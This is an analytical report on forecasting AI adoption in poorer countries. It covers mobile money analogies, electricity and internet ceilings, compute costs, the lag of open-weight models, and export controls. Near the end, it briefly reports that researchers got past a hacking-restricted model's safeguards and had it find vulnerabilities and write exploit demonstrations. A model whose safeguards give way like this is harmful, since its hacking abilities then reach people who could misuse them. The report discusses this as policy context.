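West Africa has almost caught up with East Africa in registered mobile money accounts, but it has little more than half as many accounts in monthly use. Forecasts of AI adoption that count sign-ups could mislead in the same way.

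### Did M-Pesa reduce poverty?

Much of the enthusiasm for leapfrogging rests on one estimate, that M-Pesa had lifted 194,000 Kenyan households, or 2 percent of the total, out of extreme poverty (Suri and Jack, *The long-run poverty and gender impacts of mobile money*, *Science*, 2016).

Suri and Jack counted the agents within one kilometre of each household, measured how much that number grew between 2008 and 2010, and compared how households in the same area were living in 2014. They could not simply compare users with non-users, because early adopters tend to be better off anyway. Earlier tests had suggested that Safaricom's agents did not spread first to places that were already doing better. They multiplied the estimated effect by the average growth in agents and the number of households in Kenya to get the 194,000.

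The effects were larger for households headed by women. Female-headed households that gained six agents nearby consumed 18.5 percent more per person than those that gained none, and their rate of extreme poverty was 9.2 percentage points lower. Across all households, the effect on consumption growth since 2008 was indistinguishable from zero, although the effect on poverty was clear.

The survey also shrank from 3,000 households to 1,608 in 2014, after the researchers dropped Nairobi and lost 35 percent of the households elsewhere. *A close look at the long-term impacts of mobile money study* adds that growth in the number of agents was related to the use of bank accounts in 2008, which weakens the claim that their spread was effectively random. It also stresses that the method estimates the effect of having agents nearby, not the effect of using M-Pesa.

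Bateman, Duvendack and Loubere make broader objections in *Is fin-tech the new panacea for poverty alleviation and local development?* Suri and Jack found that many women had moved from farming into small businesses. The critics reply that 46 percent of small Kenyan businesses close within a year, that new traders take customers from existing ones, and that mobile money made it easier to fall into debt. The closure argument is the weakest, because Suri and Jack measured consumption at least four years after the agents arrived, by which time many of the failed businesses would have closed. The argument about lost customers is stronger, because if a household with agents nearby took trade from a neighbour without them, comparing the two would count the neighbour's loss as part of the benefit.

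The estimate is plausible but uncertain, and its size matters to a forecaster as much as its accuracy. Even if the estimate is right, a service that reached 97 percent of households lifted only 2 percent of them out of extreme poverty.

### Is AI the next leapfrog?

People who expect AI to leapfrog point out that many of its future users already have phones. A basic chatbot is free and needs no agent, so people can start using it in minutes. The World Bank writes that AI could let developing countries do in a decade what might otherwise take a century. It estimates that AI could make 16.2 percent of jobs in developing countries meaningfully more productive, not far below the 18.7 percent in high-income countries. Most of its examples involve scarce expertise, such as medical diagnosis and farming advice. AI might give a district some of what a specialist provides before one arrives, much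 as M-Pesa gave people some of what a bank provides without a nearby branch.

The World Bank's forecast depends on governments quickly closing gaps in power, connectivity, skills and institutions. *AI won't be the next leapfrog miracle*, an essay on the blog Under Development, gives gaps like these as one of several reasons to expect less. Besides electricity, devices and internet access, AI needs data that resemble local conditions. When researchers tested a dermatology app on dark skin in Uganda, its top five suggestions included the correct diagnosis only 17 percent of the time, although its developers had reported about 70 percent accuracy on their own data. Mobile money did not have this problem because a transfer of 100 shillings works the same way everywhere.

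Organisations also need the capacity to use what AI gives them. In an experiment with Indian textile firms, free consulting raised productivity by 17 percent, but slowly, and most firms never adopted freely available practices on their own. The essay adds that AI helps most with office work, and poor countries have few office jobs.

It also argues that information is often not what people lack. Programmes that advise farmers often raise their knowledge without reliably raising their yields or profits, because the farmers cannot get credit or sell a surplus. An AI that detects tumours does little for patients who cannot afford chemotherapy.

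The two sides are partly arguing about different things, adoption and benefit. A lack of electricity and devices limits how many people can use AI, so it lowers the adoption ceiling. Farmers' lack of credit and hospitals' lack of drugs limit how much good AI does, but they would not stop people from using it. M-Pesa shows that adoption and benefit can differ widely. A forecast of the adoption rate should therefore give most weight to obstacles to use, although people may eventually abandon a chatbot whose advice they cannot act on.

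Grid electricity is the best evidence against the idea that investors and governments will pay for missing infrastructure if AI is useful enough. The essay notes that electricity has been useful for 140 years, yet about 600 million people in sub-Saharan Africa still lack it. Like a landline company, a power company has to run a line to each home, and a poor rural household may buy too little power to repay the cost. Mobile masts removed the need to run a telephone line to each home, but no equally cheap replacement for the grid appeared. M-Pesa could spread anyway because a basic phone needs little power. It reached most Kenyan households when only about 23 percent of the population had electricity.

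Even mobile money, which bypassed bank branches, depended on an existing phone network. The World Bank similarly finds that firms in developing countries adopted AI quickly because they had already adopted other digital technologies. AI can spread fast among people who have the technology and infrastructure it needs, but it cannot leapfrog those requirements.

The order of adoption also weakens the comparison with M-Pesa. Mobile money did best in poorer countries, where the problem it solved was worst, but AI use has so far been higher in richer ones. Claude use, relative to working-age population, was 4.6 times the world average in Singapore, 0.27 times in India and 0.2 times in Nigeria. If AI were following mobile money's pattern, the shortage of doctors and teachers in poor countries should have led to unusually high use there, but there is little sign of that yet.

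### Choosing a comparison

No earlier technology resembles a chatbot in every respect, but some features matter more to a forecast than others.

| Feature | Mobile phones | Mobile money | Grid electricity | Chatbots |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Value to the first user in a village | Some, for calls to people elsewhere | Almost none without an agent | Full | Nearly full |
| What the user needs first | A signal and a way to charge | A basic phone and an agent nearby | A power line nearby | Usually a smartphone, data and a language the model handles |
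| Cost of starting | A SIM card and a cheap handset | Free, with a fee per transfer | Connection and wiring | Free for basic use, apart from data |
| Who can hold it back | The telecoms regulator | The central bank | The power company or the state budget | The AI company or the government |
| Where it did best | Mostly markets with competing operators | Poorer countries with light rules | Richer countries | Richer countries |
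| Typical path in poor countries | Steep S-curve | Take-off or stall | Slow and incomplete | Fast growth from a low base |

The first row matters most when choosing a model. A farmer can ask a chatbot a question even if nobody else in the district uses one, so general chatbots don't need a critical mass of users the way mobile money does. Mobile internet is therefore the closest guide to the share of Nigerian adults who use AI, since it requires nearly the same equipment and skills. There is still perhaps a one in ten chance that the share stalls near the current 10 percent. This could happen if companies restrict their free services, or if people who are not yet online find chatbots much less useful than the early users did.

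Mobile money is the better comparison for services that depend on local partners. A ministry's farm advice line needs extension officers to promote it and suppliers to stock what it recommends, and neither will make the effort until enough farmers call. A forecast for such a service should include a probability of failure from the start. The ministry could use the number of officers actively signing up farmers in the first year or so as an early sign of whether the service will succeed, as the number of agents was for M-Pesa. For a hospital or university that wants to run models on its own machines, the slow spread of grid electricity is a better comparison.

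## Electricity, internet access and devices

Infrastructure limits how many people could use AI even if everyone wanted to. A forecaster can estimate this limit by counting the people who have electricity, an internet connection and a suitable device.

### Where the gap between North and South opens

For early 2026, Microsoft lists the share of people in the Global North and South who have electricity, use the internet, have basic digital skills and use AI. Dividing each share by the one before it gives the share of people at one stage who reach the next.

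| Stage | North | South | North, of those at the previous stage | South, of those at the previous stage | Part of the gap (logarithms, rounded) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Electricity | 98.1% | 88.9% | 98% | 89% | 17% |
| Internet | 90.1% | 65.7% | 92% | 74% | 37% |
| Digital skills | 70.1% | 48.2% | 78% | 73% | 10% |
| AI use | 27.5% | 15.4% | 39% | 32% | 35% |

The share of people who use AI is 1.79 times as high in the North as in the South. That ratio is the product of four smaller ones: 1.10 for electricity, 1.24 for the internet, 1.06 for skills and 1.23 for the last step, using AI. On a logarithmic scale, about two thirds of the gap arises before the last step. If the South matched the North on electricity, internet and skills but kept its own rate at the last step, 22.4 percent of its people would use AI. If it matched the North only at the last step, the figure would be 18.9 percent.

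Part of this result comes from the method, however. Microsoft adjusts its AI estimates for internet penetration and the devices people use in each country, so a lower estimate of internet access would tend to lower a country's AI figure even if nobody there had changed their behaviour.

The World Bank's April 2025 estimates of ChatGPT use do not have this problem, and they suggest the opposite. They imply that about 23 percent of all people in high-income countries used ChatGPT, compared with 0.2 percent in low-income countries. On a log scale, internet access accounts for only about a quarter of that gap, and the rest comes from differences in use among people who are already online. The estimates undercount app users, which probably exaggerates the differences among people online, and they cover different country groups from Microsoft's. Electricity and internet access could plausibly explain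 between about a quarter and just over half of the difference in AI use.

The stages are also less neatly nested than they appear in the table. In several low-income countries, Microsoft's estimate of the share of people using AI is higher than the share with basic digital skills across all low-income countries, which is below 5 percent. Either many people use chatbots without those skills or Microsoft's estimates for these countries are too high.

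### Who is online in the poorest countries

The Southern average includes many people with good infrastructure. In low-income countries, fewer than half of people had electricity in 2023, according to the World Bank. ITU (2026) estimates that 32 percent of people in these countries use the internet, compared with 93 percent in high-income countries, and that 57 percent of those aged 10 and over own a mobile phone. Tech Africa News' *Today's Bulletin* (2025) reported that 14 percent of rural residents in low-income countries were online, about a third of the urban rate.

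Most people in these countries who go online do so by phone. GSMA's *The State of Mobile Internet Connectivity 2025* (2025) divides everyone else into two groups. The coverage gap consists of people who live outside the range of mobile broadband, meaning a 3G signal or better. The usage gap consists of people who live within range but do not use mobile internet. Baburajan (2026), in *GSMA Digital Africa Index 2026*, gives the figures for Africa:

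| Share of Africa's population | 2015 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Uses mobile internet on their own device | 14% | 28% |
| Usage gap | 45% | 64% |
| Coverage gap | 41% | 8% |

Mobile coverage has expanded much faster than internet use. In Eastern Africa, only 5 percent of people lack coverage, but 72 percent have coverage and don't use mobile internet. Coverage is still a serious problem in Central Africa, where 24 percent of people are out of range and only 15 percent use mobile internet.

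About 70 percent of Africans in the usage gap own no mobile device, largely because handsets cost too much. They make up about 45 percent of the continent's population, although many are small children. The rest of the usage gap, another 19 percent of the population, have a phone but do not use it to go online. TelecomLead's *Africa Mobile Internet Usage Gap Widens* put smartphone ownership at 24 percent of Africans in 2024, compared with 56 percent of people worldwide.

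The 28 percent figure excludes people who borrow a phone or use a computer at work or in an internet café. ITU's *Almost three-quarters of the population are online* (2025) reports that 36 percent of people in Africa use the internet, counting use on any device. The 36 percent figure is the better upper limit for occasional chatbot use, and 28 percent is better for daily use.

### What each kind of use requires

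An average mobile broadband subscription in a low-income country carries 3.4 gigabytes a month, according to ITU. Someone who asks a chatbot 20 questions a day would use about 5 megabytes a month at the 7.6 kilobytes per exchange that Koneva and colleagues measured. Even if a real app used ten times as much data, that would be little more than 1 percent of the average subscription's traffic.

The figures for speech and photographs in this table assume sound compressed to 24 kilobits per second and a 3-megabyte picture.

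| Use | Data | Connection | Power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text chat | About 8 kilobytes per exchange | Can be slow and patchy | A charged phone |
| Live voice chat over the internet | About 360 kilobytes a minute, both ways | Steady, with little delay | A phone charged more often |
| Photograph with a question | About 3 megabytes, or far less if the app shrinks it | A usable upload link | A charged phone |
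| Agent running on the user's computer | Little per request, but dozens of requests | No long interruptions | A computer that stays on |
| Agent running on the provider's servers | Little | Needed to start the job and collect the result | A charged phone |

The World Bank puts internet speeds in low-income and lower-middle-income countries at under 25 megabits per second, compared with over 300 in high-income countries. But 25 megabits per second is about a thousand times what compressed speech needs, so speed matters little to most people who have a working connection. It can still matter at the edge of a mast's range. Uploading a 3-megabyte photograph at 100 kilobits per second takes four minutes, while a version shrunk to 300 kilobytes takes 24 seconds.

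Agents depend more on reliable electricity and internet access. Nguyen and colleagues' coding agent sent 24 prompts for one task. If 5 percent of requests fail, the chance that all 24 succeed at the first attempt is 29 percent. Software can retry failed requests, so the usual result is a delay, but a power cut that shuts down a desktop computer stops the job. About three-quarters of firms in sub-Saharan Africa report power cuts, as do half of those in South Asia and in Latin America and the Caribbean.

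Power cuts can also shut down mobile masts, leaving even people with charged phones without service. In Zambia, which has severe power shortages, operators use an AI system to choose which equipment to keep running so that the mobile network lasts longer during an outage.

### Ways around missing infrastructure

**Charging without the grid.** In low-income countries, 63 percent of adults owned a mobile phone in 2024, while fewer than half of people had electricity. At least roughly one adult in eight must therefore own a phone without having power at home. They can charge it at a shop, from a car battery or with a small solar panel. A phone battery holds about 19 watt-hours, so a 10-watt panel can fill about two a day in good sun. A desktop machine that draws 200 watts all day uses as much energy as 250 phone charges. Small solar panels can therefore power phones for using chatbots almost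 anywhere, but they can't power a clinic's own large model.

This also means that a lack of grid power limits phone use less than Microsoft's first stage suggests, as M-Pesa's spread in Kenya showed.

**Satellite internet.** Nigeria, Rwanda, Bangladesh and Brazil have opened their markets to satellite providers such as Starlink. Satellites remove the coverage gap, but far fewer Africans now lack coverage than have it and don't use mobile internet. Baburajan reports that 270 million people worldwide lack mobile broadband coverage and that 46 percent of them live in Africa. About 30 percent of Africans within coverage use mobile internet. If satellites reached everyone else and the same share signed up, use would rise by only 2.4 percentage points. The same calculation for Central Africa gives a rise of nearly 5 points from a base of 15 percent, so satellites could matter a good deal there.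 Shared connections at schools or clinics are more realistic than one per household, since a satellite terminal usually costs much more than a cheap phone.

**Text messages and phone calls.** A developer can connect a hosted model to an ordinary phone number, so users need neither a smartphone nor mobile data. This route has the largest potential audience. In Africa, it could reach 47 percent of the population on phones they already have, made up of the 28 percent who use mobile internet and the 19 percent who own a phone but do not.

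The Rori tutor showed that pupils can learn by text message, and M-Pesa showed that a service on basic phones can reach nearly every household in a country. Neither proves that millions of people would hold open-ended conversations with a frontier model by text message. Literacy is another obstacle. The World Bank reports that in 2022 more than 89 percent of 10-year-olds in sub-Saharan Africa could not read and understand a simple text. A voice line avoids that problem if the model understands the caller's language, but somebody has to pay for the calls.

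Offline models that run on a phone, such as the Nuru leaf-diagnosis app, need no signal, but they can do much less than a frontier model and require a capable phone. Only 52 percent of Africa's mobile internet users, or about 15 percent of the population, have a 4G or 5G smartphone. The true reach of offline models is probably somewhat higher, because some older smartphones could run a very small model and the figure excludes smartphone owners who never go online. It is still well below the reach of a phone line connected to a hosted model. Offline models are therefore most useful for people who have a good phone and work out of range, such as agricultural extension officers.

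### How fast the ceilings are rising

According to the World Bank, internet use worldwide rose from 16 percent to over 70 percent in two decades, or nearly three percentage points a year. In Africa, mobile internet use rose by 1.4 points a year between 2015 and 2025, while 4G coverage rose by 7.6 points a year.

Wider coverage accounts for nearly two thirds of the doubling in Africa's mobile internet use, measured in logarithms. The share of Africans within range of a signal rose from 59 to 92 percent, while the share of those within range who used mobile internet rose from 24 to 30 percent. Complete coverage would now increase the number of users by less than a tenth, even if newly covered people took up mobile internet as readily as everyone else. Future growth therefore has to come mostly from people who already have a signal.

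Three ways of extending the record to 2030 give these results for Africa:

| Assumption | Uses mobile internet in 2030 |
|---|---|
| Coverage reaches 97%, and use among those covered keeps rising at its past pace | 33% |
| Use keeps rising by 1.4 points a year | 35% |
| Use keeps growing by 7.2% a year | 40% |

The lower end is more likely. Use rose by only about one point between 2024 and 2025. The GSMA reports that about 160 million people worldwide started using mobile internet in 2025, down from 190 million in 2024. It expects more expensive memory chips to raise handset prices further.

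The GSMA counts the whole population and Microsoft counts people aged 15 to 64, so the forecaster has to convert these shares before comparing them with Microsoft's AI figures. About two in five Africans are under 15. If none of them used mobile internet, 33 to 40 percent of the whole population would equal 55 to 67 percent of people aged 15 and over. Some children under 15 go online, so the real range is lower.

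Revisions to past estimates can also mislead forecasters. ITU's 2025 edition put internet use in low-income countries at 23 percent, and its 2026 edition puts it at 32 percent. The nine-point difference is not one year's growth, because ITU updates its past estimates with every edition. A forecaster can avoid this error by calculating growth from two years' figures in the same edition.

Once the forecaster has a projection for internet access, the simplest forecast for AI is:

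AI use = share of people online × share of those people who use AI

Nigeria shows why the forecaster should project internet access and AI use among internet users separately. If internet use there keeps growing by about two points a year, it would be about 44 percent in early 2026 and 53 percent in 2030. Microsoft's 10.1 percent figure for AI use would then equal about 23 percent of Nigerian internet users, ignoring the difference in age groups. If that share stayed the same, AI use would reach only about 12 percent by 2030. If it rose to half, AI use would reach about 27 percent. The four-year forecast therefore depends more on how many internet users start using AI than on how many Nigerians come online.

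## Compute access, open-weight models and release restrictions

Most Nigerians who start using AI before 2030 will use hosted models and won't need a powerful computer. Local computing power, or compute, matters more to organisations that want to adapt a model or run it themselves, and to anyone who loses access to a hosted model because a company or government withdraws it.

### When a country needs its own compute

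A developer can adapt a hosted model without any local compute by adding instructions and local documents to each request. Fine-tuning does need compute, because it continues a model's training on new examples, such as medical consultations in Hausa. It runs on GPUs, chips that carry out many calculations at once. In 2025 specialist cloud companies typically charged $2 to $4 an hour for an Nvidia H100, a common data-centre GPU. At $3 an hour per chip, a fine-tuning job using eight H100s for two days costs about $1,150, and a university can rent the chips abroad.

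Running the adapted model costs more than making it. Renting one H100 all year at that price costs about $26,000. If it writes 30 tokens a second and a typical answer is 300 tokens long, a clinic that asks 100 questions a day would use the chip for about 17 minutes a day but pay for all 24 hours. The provider of a hosted model fills the idle time with other customers' requests. A hosted model is therefore the better choice for a small organisation unless the law requires its records to stay in the country, its connection is too unreliable, or it has reason to fear being cut off from the service.

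Training a frontier model is far beyond the means of any low-infrastructure country. The research group Epoch AI estimates the number of arithmetic operations used to train many well-known models. The table converts four of these estimates into time and money, assuming that each chip sustains 400 trillion operations a second, roughly the speed of an H100 in training.

| Model | Training operations | Time on 1,000 chips | Cost at $3 per chip-hour |
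|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-20b (OpenAI, open-weight) | 5.5 × 10²³ | 16 days | $1.1 million |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 (open-weight) | 4.2 × 10²⁴ | 4 months | $9 million |
| GPT-5 | 6.6 × 10²⁵ | 5 years | $140 million |
| Grok 4 | 5.0 × 10²⁶ | 40 years | $1 billion |

Epoch AI calls its figures for GPT-5 and Grok 4 speculative, and the costs leave out salaries, data and failed experiments, which can exceed the cost of the final run. A government could find $9 million, but it would have much more trouble finding engineers who know how to spend it well, and the result would be a model that anyone can already download for free.

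### Where the chips are

Low-income countries have roughly 7 percent of the world's people but less than 0.1 percent of its co-location capacity, so their capacity per person is less than a seventieth of the world average. Co-location figures leave out the data centres that the biggest cloud companies build for themselves, but adding those would not raise the poorest countries' share much. Amazon, Microsoft and Google all chose South Africa for their first African cloud regions. In March 2025 Cassava Technologies, a pan-African company, announced that it would install Nvidia's AI chips in South Africa first and then in Egypt, Kenya, Morocco and Nigeria. None of the five is a low-income country. Forecasters should count only chips that are running, since companies announce data centres long before they have the electricity to run them.

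Distance from the data center makes little difference to a chatbot's users, because sending a request from Lagos to Johannesburg or Europe adds a fraction of a second to an answer that takes several seconds to generate. But the data center's location affects who can interfere with the service. A Nigerian hospital that rents chips in another country depends on that country's government, the cloud company and the government that controls exports of the chips.

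### From the frontier to a downloadable model

Open-weight models are the main protection against being cut off, so it matters how far they trail the frontier. Epoch AI's latest general estimate of the lag is four months. It covers 1 January to 28 May 2026 and uses the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many benchmarks into one number.

For each day in that period, Epoch AI found the open-weight model with the highest score so far. It then looked for the most recent date on which the best model of any kind was not significantly better. The lag for that day is the time since that date, and the average lag is four months.

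The result depends heavily on what "significantly better" means. Epoch AI repeatedly resampled the benchmark scores and recalculated the index each time. It counted an open-weight model as having caught up if the model beat the closed one in at least 5 percent of these recalculations, so a model that is probably weaker can pass. When Epoch AI required the open-weight model's own score to be higher, the average lag rose to six months.

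The lag grows by a day every day until someone releases a better open-weight model, so a forecaster who measures it just after a major release will get a lower figure than one who measures it just before. Kimi K2.6, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot, came out on 20 April 2026 with a score of 151.6. Google's Gemini 3 Pro had scored 153.5 the previous November, so on the stricter test Kimi K2.6 was already at least five months behind at release.

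The gap averaged 8 points, which suggests a lag nearer the longer estimate. The frontier rose from 150.0 with GPT-5 in August 2025 to 159.4 with GPT-5.5 Pro in April 2026, or about 1.1 points a month. At that pace, a gain of 8 points takes about seven months.

Public benchmarks also tend to understate how far open-weight models lag behind closed ones. Developers can tune a model to do well on public tests, and Epoch AI notes that open-weight models do worse on private ones, whose questions are unpublished. *How far behind are open models?* used about 110 data points from 17 benchmarks and found that open models were roughly four to six months behind on public tests and eight to ten months behind on private ones. Each data point is the time between the first closed model to pass a given score and the first open model to do so. The method requires judging whether an untested model might have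 passed the score earlier, and the post discards doubtful cases.

Estimates for particular skills mostly fall between those two ranges:

| Skill | Date of estimate | Lag behind closed models |
|---|---|---|
| General (Epoch AI) | May 2026 | 4 months, or 6 on the stricter test |
| Visual reasoning about furniture assembly (Epoch AI) | September 2026 | About 7 months |
| Cyber tasks (Epoch AI) | October 2026 | 6 to 7 months |

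Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) estimated that GLM-5.2, an open-weight model that the Chinese company Z.ai released in June 2026, was four to seven months behind the frontier on cyber tasks. It did about as well as a Claude model from February 2026 on short tasks, and about as well as one from November 2025 on longer simulated attacks. AISI's earlier tests had found a gap of six to ten months. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) agreed that GLM-5.2 was probably the strongest open-weight model for cyber work at its release, but judged it significantly weaker than the best closed American models. The two assessments are compatible because frontier models can improve a lot in a few months.

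It is unclear whether the lag is shrinking. Epoch AI's average was three months for January 2023 to October 2025 and slightly longer in 2026, while the British cyber estimate has fallen. A range of four to ten months seems reasonable for planning, with lags in the upper half more likely for demanding work.

All these estimates measure the lag from the public release of a closed model. Companies sometimes hold back their best models for months, so the lag behind the models inside their laboratories is longer. The difference hardly matters to a hospital in Malawi, which can't use an unreleased model, but it would matter to a government trying to predict when a dangerous ability will become widely available.

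### From a downloadable model to a machine someone owns

The best open-weight models are too large for almost anyone to run at home, so in a second estimate, from August 2025, Epoch AI compared the frontier with models that fit on a single gaming GPU. It concluded that someone with Nvidia's RTX 5090, which then cost under $2,500, could run models as good as the frontier models of six to twelve months earlier.

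This lag is also measured from the frontier, so adding it to the first one would count part of the delay twice. Open-weight models of any size were then about three months behind the frontier, which leaves roughly three to nine months between the best open-weight model and one that fits on a gaming card.

The range comes from four measures. Small models were 6.3 months behind on a combined index from the company Artificial Analysis, 7.3 on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning, and 7.4 on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. The lag was longest, at 12.4 months, on LMArena, the measure closest to everyday use, where people compare two anonymous answers and choose the better one.

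LG's EXAONE 4.0, with 32 billion parameters, is a typical case. It scored 74 percent on GPQA Diamond in July 2025, about the same as the 75 percent OpenAI's o1 scored in December 2024. Smaller models can perform much less evenly across tests. A Tencent model with 4 billion parameters scored 61 percent on GPQA Diamond, compared with 47 percent for Claude 3 Opus, one of the best models of early 2024. But it scored 52 percent on MMLU-Pro, where Claude 3 Opus scored 70 percent. It had probably learned to do well on one kind of question, so a user who chose it for its science score would get worse results on other tasks.

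**How much memory a model needs.** A GPU works quickly only if the whole model fits in its own memory. Epoch AI adds up three parts:

memory = weights + conversation cache + overhead

The weights are the model's parameters. Developers usually publish them at 16-bit precision, which takes 2 bytes per parameter. Rounding them to about 4 bits, called quantisation, cuts this to an average of 0.54 bytes and makes the answers slightly worse. The cache stores the conversation so far, and the overhead is the memory the software uses.

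One example is a model with 27 billion parameters and a graphics card sold as having 24 gigabytes of memory. Computers count memory in gibibytes (GiB), which are about 7 percent larger than gigabytes, so the card has 22.4 GiB.

1. At 4 bits, the weights take 27 billion × 0.54 bytes, or 13.6 GiB.
2. A conversation of 8,000 tokens takes about 6.6 GiB.
3. The software takes about 2 GiB.

The total is 22.2 GiB, so the model just fits. At 16 bits the weights alone would take 50 GiB, more than twice what the card holds. By the same calculation, the limit for the RTX 5090, which has 29.8 GiB, is about 40 billion parameters.

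Long conversations leave less memory for a model's weights. Models that reason step by step can write 20,000 tokens for one question, which increases the cache to about 15 GiB. On the RTX 5090, that leaves 12.8 GiB for the weights, enough for about 25 billion parameters instead of 40 billion. An agent that works for an hour needs an even smaller model or a machine with more memory.

| Parameters | Weights at 16 bits | Weights at 4 bits | Smallest machine likely to run it at 4 bits |
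|---|---|---|---|
| 4 billion | 7.5 GiB | 2.0 GiB | A good phone |
| 27 billion | 50 GiB | 13.6 GiB | A gaming PC with 24 gigabytes of graphics memory |
| 122 billion | 227 GiB | 61 GiB | A desktop machine with 128 gigabytes, such as the DGX Spark |
| 2.8 trillion | 5,215 GiB | 1,408 GiB | Several data-centre servers |

The last row is Kimi K3, which Moonshot released in July 2026, according to Tunguz (2026). Holding its weights would take at least 48 RTX 5090 cards. These would cost $120,000 at $2,500 each and draw about 28 kilowatts, not counting the computers around them. Alibaba previewed a model with 2.4 trillion parameters in the same week. If the best open-weight models keep growing like this, the gap between what people can download and what they can run on their own machines will widen.

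The gap between small and frontier models may narrow. In 2025, small models were gaining 125 points a year on LMArena, compared with 80 for frontier models. Epoch AI's list of studies showed no newer estimate for consumer hardware by the end of October 2026. Some software can also keep part of a model in the computer's ordinary memory, which allows larger models but makes them much slower.

Open models in general lagged the frontier by about four months more on private tests than on public benchmarks. If the same is true of small models, frontier performance would take about 10 to 16 months to reach a gaming card. The lag could be longer still, because Epoch AI thinks small models are more likely than others to be tuned for particular tests.

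Hardware prices can add further delay. A $2,500 graphics card costs more than two years' average income in a low-income country, not counting import duty or the price of the computer. The card draws up to 575 watts, and running it at that power all day uses about as much energy as charging 700 phones. Higher memory chip prices would raise the price of both graphics cards and phones.

Few farmers or pupils will run a near-frontier model themselves, but a university, bank, ministry or local company serving thousands of people from a few machines might. Others can pay per request to use an open-weight model, because any company with enough GPUs may host it. Epoch AI tested some Chinese models this way, through the hosting companies Fireworks and Together.

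### Decisions that stop the clock

So far, a country's access to a new model has depended on money and hardware, but companies and governments can also decide who gets it and when. On a diffusion curve, such a decision changes when adoption starts, and if it lasts long enough, it can also lower the maximum level of adoption.

American AI companies publish lists of the countries where they offer their services. OpenAI's list has excluded China, Russia, Iran and Cuba. Most low-infrastructure countries are on the lists, so the more pressing risk for them is being removed.

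In January 2025, just before it left office, the Biden administration published the AI Diffusion Rule, which would have limited sales of advanced AI chips. The rule would have let about 18 close allies buy freely, blocked almost all sales to countries under American arms embargoes, such as China, and limited most others, including much of Africa, to about 50,000 advanced GPUs each over several years. Orders of up to about 1,700 GPUs would not have counted towards the limit.

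That rule would have done little direct harm in low-infrastructure countries. The exempt order of 1,700 chips would have cost about $50 million at roughly $30,000 a chip, and could train a model like DeepSeek-V3.2 in about ten weeks. Lack of money and electricity would have stopped most of these countries long before they reached the limit.

The Trump administration withdrew the rule in May 2025, before companies had to comply with it, and promised a replacement. Jenner & Block's *What’s Next for the AI Diffusion Rule* listed possible changes, including abolishing the country groups or ending the exemption for small orders. Ending the exemption could affect poor countries more than the original limit would have, because a university that wants eight chips is less able than a large cloud company to handle an export licence application.

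In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model with unusually strong hacking abilities, and gave it only to selected organisations to help them secure their software. On 9 June Anthropic released two successors built on the same underlying model. It gave Mythos 5 to a small group of trusted partners and released Fable 5 to the public with strong safeguards that block requests related to hacking.

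Three days later the US Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a licence to let any foreign person, inside or outside the United States, use either model (Khawam, 2026, *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*). Anthropic could not check its users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day, 19 days after the order. Mythos 5 returned first to a set of American organisations, while Anthropic was still negotiating access for its international partners.

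Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that the government was worried because researchers at Amazon had got past Fable 5's safeguards and had it find software vulnerabilities. In one case, the model also wrote code demonstrating an exploit. Anthropic then tested other models, and many less capable ones found the same vulnerabilities. Every model it tried could write the same demonstration, including Kimi K2.7 from Moonshot, which had published the weights of its earlier Kimi models. Anthropic had an interest in this result, though anyone with access to the models could check it. Cody (2026), in *Why Washington’s AI Export Control Couldn’t Hold*, argues that the government reversed its order partly because people could get comparable abilities elsewhere. The additional safeguards Anthropic agreed to explain the reversal at least as well.

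On 25 June, Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) reported that the government had asked OpenAI to give its next models, the GPT-5.6 series, only to approved partners at first. It was the first time the US government had asked an American company to restrict a model before release. OpenAI started the limited preview the next day, but objected in *Previewing GPT-5.6 Sol* to making this kind of government process the long-term default. The general release followed on 9 July, as announced in Nextgov's *OpenAI’s advanced GPT-5.6 models to be publicly released* (2026).

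The two-week wait applied to three models, Sol, Terra and Luna. According to the Center for AI Safety's *AISN #76*, OpenAI regarded only Sol as an advance on earlier models. The request therefore also delayed two less capable models, although governments worry about strong hacking abilities.

More delays of this kind are likely. *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (Center for American Progress, 2026) reports that the administration finished a "voluntary" framework for new frontier models in early August but did not publish it. The June presidential order behind the framework says that it creates no licensing requirement, but the think tank, a critic of the administration, argues that the order made refusal unrealistic. The framework was still secret in mid-October. *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) lists unknowns including which models the framework covers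 and whether it prevents companies from sharing models with foreign governments. The question about foreign governments is serious for a ministry in a poor country that plans a service around one American model.

| Decision | What it held back | How long | What people could use instead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Country lists | Official access in China, Iran, Cuba and others | Years, with no end date | Chinese services, or a VPN |
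| Chip rule of January 2025 | Large chip orders by most countries | Withdrawn before it applied | Chips rented abroad |
| Mythos Preview | Public access to the model | About two months, until Fable 5 | Older Claude models and rivals |
| Order of 12 June 2026 | Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | 19 days for Fable 5 | Older Claude models, GPT-5.5, Kimi K2.7 |
| GPT-5.6 preview | General access to three models | 13 days | GPT-5.5 and rivals |

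### Does a restriction delay use or change the supplier?

A simple rule gives a first answer. Let *R* be how long the restriction lasts, and *L* how long it takes until another supplier offers an equally capable model. Then

delay = the smaller of *R* and *L*

For the June order, *R* was 19 days and *L* was probably several months for Fable 5's full abilities, so the delay was 19 days. For a country that American companies exclude for years, *R* is very long and *L* is the capability lag, so users there wait perhaps four to ten months for each new ability and then get it from another supplier. Long restrictions therefore mostly change who supplies the ability, though short ones may have no effect beyond a brief delay.

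The rule assumes that the restriction does not change *L*, which may be wrong. Chinese developers learn partly from American models. Anthropic has accused Alibaba of trying to extract Claude's abilities through almost 29 million exchanges, the Center for AI Safety reports. If American companies release fewer models to the public, competitors have less to copy, and *L* may lengthen for everyone who relies on open-weight models. Restrictions could also shorten *L* by bringing Chinese companies more customers and revenue. RANE's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026) warns that they could hand Chinese rivals a victory in both developing competing models and selling them abroad.

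Khawam argues that export controls on open-weight models can still work, but only at the right chokepoints. Published weights can't be recalled, so a country that has already downloaded a model can keep using it whatever the US or Chinese government later decides, as long as it has machines to run it on. Without those machines, it depends on a hosting company, and many of those are American.

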